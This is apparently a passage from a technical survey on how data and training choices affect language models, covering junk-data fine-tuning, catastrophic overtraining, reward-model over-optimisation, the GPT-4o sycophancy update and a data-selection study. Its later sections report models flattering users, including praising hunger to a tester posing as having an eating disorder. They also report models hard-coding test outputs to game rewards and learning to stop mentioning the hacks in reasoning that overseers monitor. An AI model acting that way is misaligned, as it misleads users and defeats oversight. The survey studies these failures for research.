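| Long posts without reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, over half of the 20-point drop from short, popular posts, so much of the damage to reasoning was not specific to junk. The retrieval results are better evidence that the posts themselves did harm, since web pages lowered that score by only 3.6 points and junk lowered it by 22.9. In most of its wrong answers on the reasoning test, the model trained on junk skipped the reasoning and answered directly, as might be expected after training on very short texts. But selecting posts by popularity alone widened the gap in reasoning scores between junk and control more than selecting by length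 alone, so length was not the only factor.

The effect was smaller in other models. Qwen3 4B, a more recent model, scored 86.4 on reasoning after training on junk posts and 90.3 after training on the control posts. When Xing and colleagues instead had a language model sort posts by content quality, the gap for Llama 3 8B narrowed from 14.9 to 8.9 points. It closed when better posts made up 20% of the mix.

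These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, whose models trained from scratch on a mix of good and bad text. In the social media experiment, junk was the last text the model trained on before instruction tuning, with no ordinary pages alongside it. Even after instruction tuning on 50,000 examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk, the model's reasoning score remained 17.3 points below the original model's.

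The retrieval score depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the usual rate, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0 after training on junk. At a tenth of that rate it scored 87.6, though it fitted the new posts less closely. At ten times the usual rate, it scored 11.6 after junk and only 40.3 after the control posts.

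## Longer pre-training that makes fine-tuned models worse

Developers usually fine-tune a language model before releasing it, often on example requests and answers. Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the base model (the model after pre-training) already had, which researchers call forgetting. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where longer pre-training made the fine-tuned model worse. Developers expect the opposite, because longer pre-training usually gives a better base model. The paper's term for this effect is catastrophic overtraining, which means that past a certain number of tokens, more pre-training lowers performance after a later change to the parameters, such as fine-tuning.

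### The OLMo-1B checkpoints

The main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of them, the earliest saved after 0.04 trillion tokens of training and the latest after about 3 trillion, which is about 150 times what the Chinchilla study recommended for a model of this size. That study sought the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but developers often train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run.

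Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on two sets of requests with good answers, Anthropic-HH (180,000 examples) and a random 200,000 examples from TULU. They also used LLaVA, a method that attaches an image-processing network to the language model and trains it to answer questions about pictures. For instruction tuning, they tried seven learning rates on each checkpoint, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following by having another language model judge whether an answer beats one from a fixed reference model. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs.

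The base model kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token version, about 2 points lower on the ARC science questions, and lower on tests of common sense. Its overall performance fell to the level of the 1.5-trillion-token version. Fine-tuning on TULU also gave worse results when pre-training went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on LLaVA, scores on questions about pictures kept rising with more pre-training, but scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell.

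Early stopping on the base model's validation loss would not have helped, because the base model was still improving.

A drop of 2 or 3 points is small, and all the checkpoints come from a single pre-training run. Repeating the fine-tuning three times reduces the effect of luck in fine-tuning, but not in pre-training. The learning rate also fell during that run, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in more than the number of tokens. The effect did not appear in OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, when it was pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

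### Why later checkpoints lose more

Springer and colleagues propose that a change of fixed size damages a model more the longer it has been pre-trained. They call this progressive sensitivity. Early in pre-training, the base model improves faster than the damage grows, so the fine-tuned model improves too. Later, the base model improves more slowly, and the growing damage can outweigh the gain.

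They tested this on models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters. They trained a separate model for each budget, from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, so that the final learning rate no longer differed between budgets. They then added random noise to the parameters and measured perplexity on web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. For noise of a given size, the damage grew steadily with the number of pre-training tokens. As the budget increased, the perplexity of the noisy models therefore fell at first and then rose. With more noise, the rise began at a smaller budget.

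A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how the U arises. A network must learn four patterns, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and it learns the strongest first. It represents each pattern as the product of two parameters, which start close to zero. An unlearned pattern of strength s adds s² to the loss. Once the network has learned it, both parameters equal √s, so their product is s and the pattern adds nothing to the loss.

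Adding independent noise with variance v to every parameter increases the loss by an average of 2vs for each learned pattern, because moving one of the pattern's two parameters by a small amount δ changes their product by δ√s. For a pattern the network has not learned, noise in one parameter does little because the other is close to zero. The table leaves out a small constant that is the same in every row.

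| Patterns learned | Loss without noise | Loss with v = 0.25 | Loss with v = 0.75 | Loss with v = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

Learning a pattern removes s² from the loss but adds 2vs, so it helps only if s is greater than 2v. The network learns the weakest patterns last, and with enough noise, learning them increases the loss. In the full version, noise also leaks from one pattern into others, and s must be greater than 2dv, where d is the number of inputs.

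A similar argument applies to fine-tuning, although it moves parameters in a particular direction rather than at random. Suppose a pattern has strength 1 in the pre-training data and 3 in the fine-tuning data. In this linear model, if the network has already learned the pattern, fine-tuning moves it to 3, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to the pre-training loss. If the network has not learned the pattern, fine-tuning leaves it at zero, which adds only 1. Springer and colleagues proved that when the two tasks differ enough, more pre-training must eventually raise the pre-training loss after fine-tuning. A penalty on moving away from the pre-trained parameters delays this, but the model then fits the new task less well. The proof covers only linear networks that learn patterns one at a time, so it does not establish that the effect is inevitable in real language models.

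Fine-tuning the small models on ten datasets had much the same effect as adding noise. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning moved the parameters about equally far however long pre-training had lasted, but it raised web-text perplexity more in models pre-trained on more tokens. At high learning rates, perplexity after fine-tuning again followed a U shape as pre-training lengthened.

Choosing the best learning rate for each model removed the rise in only some cases. With the 30-million-parameter models, web-text perplexity still eventually got worse after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, on code and on two classification tasks. On two classification tasks, perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself also got worse. A lower learning rate does less damage, but the model may fail to learn the new task. Whether longer pre-training hurts therefore depends partly on how quickly the best fine-tuning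 learning rate falls as pre-training continues.

### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training because this improves the base model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to this decay, arguing that it increases the model's sharpness. They define sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from a minimum in the most sensitive direction.

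If fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance Δ in a direction with curvature h, the pre-training loss rises by about

½ × h × Δ².

A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1 if the curvature is 20 and by 0.3 if it is 60. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* to approximate forgetting, measuring h along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the model.

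The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.01 and h is 300, this factor is −2, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. Training can settle only where h is below 2/η, which is 200 here. Lowering η to 0.001 raises the limit to 2,000 and lets training enter much sharper regions. Language models are trained with noisy steps of varying size, so this limit may not apply to them exactly.

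Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness at different stages of pre-training for five language models by adding noise and measuring how much the predictions changed. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, had a constant learning rate for most of pre-training. In both models, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. Forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone caused forgetting, it should have grown throughout pre-training.

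A direct test did not confirm this explanation. Rofin and colleagues continued pre-training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with the rate decaying over the second half. Sharpness changed similarly in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the test was too short or that switching to a different dataset affected the result, and they acknowledge that their evidence for a causal link is only correlational.

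Experiments that vary the learning rate schedule from the start give better evidence that decay matters. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters using six schedules with decay and one without. Without decay, the base models' validation loss was higher than with the best alternative, by 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.13 for the larger. After fine-tuning, the models trained without decay scored higher on average than those from the best schedule with decay, by a slight 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.1 points for the larger. Watts and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 60 million parameters. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but limiting the decay to the last 5% gave the best trade-off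 between learning and forgetting after fine-tuning on code.

The number of tokens may matter as well as learning-rate decay. All of Springer and colleagues' small models ended with a learning rate of zero, but those with more pre-training were still more sensitive. Their learning rates also decayed over more steps, so the longer decay may have contributed too.

Curvature at the minimum also does not fully explain the damage. In Springer and colleagues' 30-million-parameter models, large changes raised the loss much more than the curvature formula predicted, while in Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, the formula usually predicted too large a rise. In both cases, it worked well only for small changes.

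### Reducing the damage

If sharpness contributes to forgetting, pre-training that avoids sharp regions should reduce forgetting. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding parameters whose loss stays low even after the small change that raises it most. Each step first moves the parameters a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, then computes an update that would reduce the loss from there and applies it to the original parameters. This roughly doubles the computation.

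They pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on code. Among models that had learned the code equally well, fine-tuning raised the pre-training loss by 0.5 after ordinary pre-training but by only 0.1 after sharpness-aware pre-training. The advantage remained when the base models had the same loss, so slower training does not fully explain it. On code, mathematics and music data, ordinary models forgot more as the base model improved beyond a certain point, but the sharpness-aware models showed no such reversal within the range tested.

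The method also worked on a larger model when used only late in pre-training, which takes less compute. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used the method for a further 50 billion. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, and by 35% after instruction tuning, but did not reduce it after fine-tuning on music data. The base model's average benchmark score was slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2.

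Changing the fine-tuning method can help without any new pre-training. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU and again found that ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results for later checkpoints. They then replaced the sudden switch between tasks with a gradual one, using the loss

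(1 − α) × pre-training loss + α × fine-tuning loss,

where α rises from 0 to 1 early in fine-tuning. With this method, results stayed level or improved as pre-training grew longer, and the best single result on TULU came from the last checkpoint. Mixing a fixed share of pre-training text into the whole of fine-tuning also reduced the decline.

This weakens the case for stopping pre-training early, since the last checkpoint of OLMo-1B was still a good starting point for a gentler method. However, both remedies need pre-training text, which a developer who downloads someone else's model may not have. Including instruction-tuning data in pre-training may also help. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in models with 135 million parameters, this reduced later forgetting of what instruction tuning had taught.

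Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate is simpler still. Rofin and colleagues compared learning rates in four models with about a billion parameters each and found that, at the same training loss on the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. They recommend the lowest rate that does not harm performance on the new task. They did not study the trade-off with held-out performance on that task, so their experiments do not show how low the rate should be.

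### Small models with many attempts

Heavy pre-training can still be the best use of a fixed amount of compute, even if it makes fine-tuning harder. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models that attempt each question several times, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. A smaller model can train on more tokens with the same training compute and make more attempts with the same inference compute.

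Researchers fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion parameters on three sets of questions. In one comparison on SciQ, a set of science questions, an 84-million-parameter model solved 66.8%, while a 347-million-parameter model solved 57.6%. Both had the same training budget, about 600 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 35 for the larger. The smaller model could make about twelve attempts and the larger one about three. Heavily trained small models also did best on the other two sets, though every score there was below 10%.

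This result is compatible with that of Springer and colleagues, who compared models of the same size with different amounts of pre-training. Roberts and colleagues compared models of different sizes using equal compute, and they measured performance on the fine-tuned task rather than forgetting. They also found that the best number of tokens per parameter was somewhat lower after fine-tuning than before. Extra attempts help only when someone can tell which answer is right, for example by running tests on a program.

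Longer pre-training can also make new facts easier to learn. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models without letting them learn from statements of countries' capitals, then restored those statements at several checkpoints. From the last checkpoint, the models needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens they would have needed to learn the capitals from the start of training. The experiment did not measure forgetting, so it doesn't show whether longer pre-training would also make these models lose more in fine-tuning.

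### When to stop, and for which sizes

For a model with about a billion parameters and ordinary instruction tuning, pre-training beyond 2.5 trillion tokens may make the fine-tuned model worse. That figure comes from one pre-training run and depends on the learning-rate schedule and the fine-tuning method, so it may differ in other setups and is worth testing. A developer can fine-tune several checkpoints with the intended method, including one from before the learning rate fell, and choose a separate learning rate for each. If the later checkpoints do worse on held-out data, mixing pre-training text into the fine-tuning data is worth trying before discarding them, because it takes far less compute than another pre-training run.

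There is little evidence on whether longer pre-training also harms larger models. OLMo-1B began to do worse at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-2-7B had reached only about 430 per parameter at 3 trillion tokens. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that point at around 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, which is close to the same ratio, but none of these studies compared fine-tuned versions of such a model at different stages of pre-training. The ratio may also be the wrong measure, since larger models may be less sensitive for other reasons.

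The results for models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters do not settle whether longer pre-training makes fine-tuned models worse. Yano and colleagues showed that the learning-rate schedule matters at 8 billion parameters, but did not show that additional tokens do harm. Rofin and colleagues showed that forgetting, measured as the drop from the base model's score, increased late in SmolLM3's pre-training. However, a better base model can lose more in fine-tuning and still score higher afterwards.

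All of these studies fine-tuned models on fixed examples. Springer et al. and Watts et al. left reinforcement learning for future work. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores given to its own answers.

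## Optimising against an imperfect reward

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each answer that a language model writes. People cannot score every answer by hand, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements. Its score is a proxy measure, which training optimises in place of the answers' actual quality. Moderate training against the proxy tends to improve the answers, but harder training can make them worse while the proxy score keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The law also applies to filters that select web text by a quality score.

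### From comparisons to a reward

To produce training data for a reward model, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts these numbers until

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of such comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

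Developers can use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a request, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Both methods move the distribution of answers away from that of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

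KL = E[log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))],

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the optimised one, and the average is over the optimised model's answers. If the starting model gives a certain answer once in a thousand attempts and the optimised model always gives it, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for the best of 100.

### A large model in place of people

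Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation would take many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

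The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and scores measured from the starting model's average, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the first formula, α sets how fast the gold score initially improves, and in both formulas β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial, not from a theory. They settled on the formula for best-of-n selection using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting model.

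### Where the gold score peaks

For best-of-n selection, the slope of R is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4. This corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
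| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives about the same quality as choosing from four, for 15,000 times the computation.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4. Lowering β by a fifth, to 0.4, raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more training before the gold score declines.

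Larger proxies brought this kind of improvement. As proxy size grew, β fell smoothly for both methods. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so under the formula, larger proxies have a later and higher peak.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

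The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Only these two sizes were compared, so a trend could have gone unnoticed.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

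Developers often keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting a divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled sooner, at a point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, so the best gold score for a given divergence did not improve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

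### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean 0. Selecting answers with a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the expected true score is

proxy score × Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average true score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. The average true score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never declines.

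Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if the longer answer is always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than those in the training data, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra length after it stops helping. The researchers had seen models trained this way write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The problem resembles distribution shift between hospitals, except that the optimisation itself causes the shift.

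If so, collecting new comparisons on the optimised model's own answers should help. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect of retraining the proxy at regular intervals, dividing the total distance d into k equal stages. They assumed that α and β stay the same at every stage and that distances add up. The gold score then rises by

β × d × log k.

In the example with β = 0.5 and a peak at d = 2.72, four stages would raise the score at that distance from 1.36 to 3.24. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short.

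The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, as one of their examples shows. The request was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would surely prefer the sponge. Scores on single questions are erratic, however.

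Human judgements can be wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Their experiment leaves out this second gap, between what people approve of and what they want.

### How much more comparison data can buy

Recent work fills in the missing rule for data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much M comparisons can improve a model's answers. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they provide no information about the quality of any others. The most anyone can do is pick the best of those 2M answers that suits the request. The highest of m normal draws exceeds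 the mean by at most about σ√(2 log m), so the gain grows extremely slowly with the amount of data. The full limit is

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given request.

If p is 1%, the limit from data is 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as many comparisons raises it by only 37%. The formula also gives a rough guide to how far to optimise. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit from data becomes the binding one at a divergence of 5.3 from the starting model, and moving further away cannot raise the ceiling.

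Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth by repeating the gold-model experiment with more recent models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each proxy to choose from up to 8,192 answers to 128 new requests, and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M.

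A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, √log M fitted better for the two larger proxies when the labels were noise-free. The growth remained slow when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, and when they gave high-scoring answers more weight instead of choosing a single answer.

These results support the earlier account and suggest that adding comparison data helps less than a power law would predict. However, they rely on a model in place of human judges, and Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing answers without training the language model. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so it explains why gains stop but not the decline past the peak, which depends on the particular proxy's errors.

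Changing the training method has not removed the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They also cite studies showing that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, reduces over-optimisation. One of these studies concluded that combining models did not eliminate it, which makes sense if the models share some errors.

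### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Commercial training is harder than the gold-model experiments because developers combine several rewards and have no gold score to check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for encouragement and received lines praising hunger.

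OpenAI trains such updates with rewards from many sources, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

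A small calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

- honest answer: 1.0 − 0.4w
- flattering answer: 0.7 + 0.2w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the weight w exceeds 0.5. Two changes that each raise w from 0 to 0.3 would pass if tested separately, since the honest answer still scores higher. Together they raise w to 0.6, and training begins to favour flattery.

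Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of requests. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

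The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for the user. Testing on users whose data was not used in training does not fix this, just as new comparisons labelled by the same gold model would not reveal that model's mistakes. The time scale was another problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

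The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process, planned to let volunteers try some models earlier, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

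The account is unusually frank about the decision, but it contains no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update. It also reports no training runs that left out one change at a time, so it does not show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The case does show that a model can improve on a company's chosen measures while getting worse in ways users notice within days. Whether less training on the same rewards would have avoided the problem is unknown.

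### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Penalising bad behaviour can also backfire if the penalty applies only to visible signs of it. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read this text to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut that does not do the intended task. Google estimated the effect of training on such text by analysing an existing small training run (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

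Suppose a programming task gives 1 point for passing a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a program that only stores the expected outputs always passes. Mentioning the shortcut in the reasoning loses 0.5 points.

| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 |
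| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, a model earns more reward for doing the task honestly than for taking a shortcut and mentioning it, but it earns the most for taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Training can therefore teach the model to stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it.

Google's figures fit this pattern. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-associated features became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

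If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone judging progress by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear that it caused the increase in hacking, since ordinary training on a flawed reward can also increase hacking. The evidence is further limited because it comes from one small run that did not contribute to any released model.

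Researchers have begun to work out how to tell apart the training pressures that could cause an unwanted trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

Reward hacking can also become less common in newer models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's small run is a reason to measure such improvements by inspecting the models' solutions as well as their reasoning.

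## Predicting the effect of a data change from small training runs

A small training run is also a proxy measure for a full-scale one. Training a large language model once for every filter, mixture or deduplication method under consideration would be too expensive, so developers train a small model on each candidate dataset with the same settings, rank the datasets by the models' scores, and train the large model on the highest-ranked one. The FineWeb team chose its processing steps in much this way.

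If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, training a model with 150 million parameters takes about 2% of the compute needed to train one with a billion. A developer could test 44 datasets at the smaller size with the compute needed for one run at the larger size.

### How a ranking can reverse

The method works only if the best dataset for a small run is also the best for a large one. Suppose dataset A consists of encyclopedia articles and dataset B of varied web pages, and the losses after training on n billion tokens are

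- A: 2.5 + 1.0 × n^(-0.3)
- B: 2.4 + 1.2 × n^(-0.3)

| Training tokens | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.50 | 3.60 |
| 4 billion | 3.16 | 3.19 |
| 10 billion | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 billion | 2.75 | 2.70 |

A test at 1 billion tokens favours A, but B is better for any run longer than about 10 billion. Fitting curves to several small runs could predict this crossing, but only if the measurements are precise. A's lead shrinks from 0.10 at 1 billion tokens to 0.03 at 4 billion. If chance made the measured lead at 4 billion 0.07 instead, the fitted curves would never cross, even with the right exponent.

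*AutoScale* (2024) reports a case in which the better of two data mixtures depended on the length of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues optimised one mixture of seven text sources for training on 0.3 billion tokens and another for 1.2 billion, then used each mixture at both lengths to train a model with 774 million parameters. Each mixture did better at the length it was meant for, with a perplexity of 46.13 against 46.31 at 0.3 billion tokens and 26.97 against 27.09 at 1.2 billion. Gaps this small could be due to chance, but the best mixture also shifted visibly as training increased from 30 million to 1.2 billion tokens. Wikipedia and scientific papers dominated at first, and then varied web text took a growing share. Kang and colleagues suggest that models gain less from text in a standard format after a while.

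The shift can also be extrapolated to larger budgets if each source lowers the loss by its own power law. The best amount of each source then grows by its own constant factor from one budget to the next. For example, if the best mixture contains 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 million of web text at one budget, and 150 million and 450 million at a larger one, the next mixture contains 225 million tokens of Wikipedia and about 1,012 million of web text. Wikipedia's share falls from 33% to 25% and then to 18%. In a test with 3 billion tokens, a model trained on a mixture extrapolated this way had an average perplexity of 21.12, compared with 21.68 for the best alternative.

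### How often small runs pick the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often rankings change by training models on 25 datasets that differed in sources, filtering and deduplication. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained each model on 100 tokens per parameter. They ran each combination of dataset and model size with three random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the data order, but stopped two of the three runs early at the smaller sizes. They scored the models by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

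The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. In about 80% of them, the dataset that gave better results at 150 million parameters also gave better results at a billion. Guessing would be right half the time. In the other 60 or so pairs, the dataset that did better in the small runs did worse at a billion. The 80% figure counts all mistakes equally, so it does not measure how much performance a developer would lose by relying on the small runs.

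Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. The ARC-Easy science questions gave reliable rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the billion-parameter runs. MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, also took little compute to predict. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, needed far larger models. SocialIQA, on everyday social situations, was difficult to predict at every size. Rankings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guesses until they were based on partly trained billion-parameter models.

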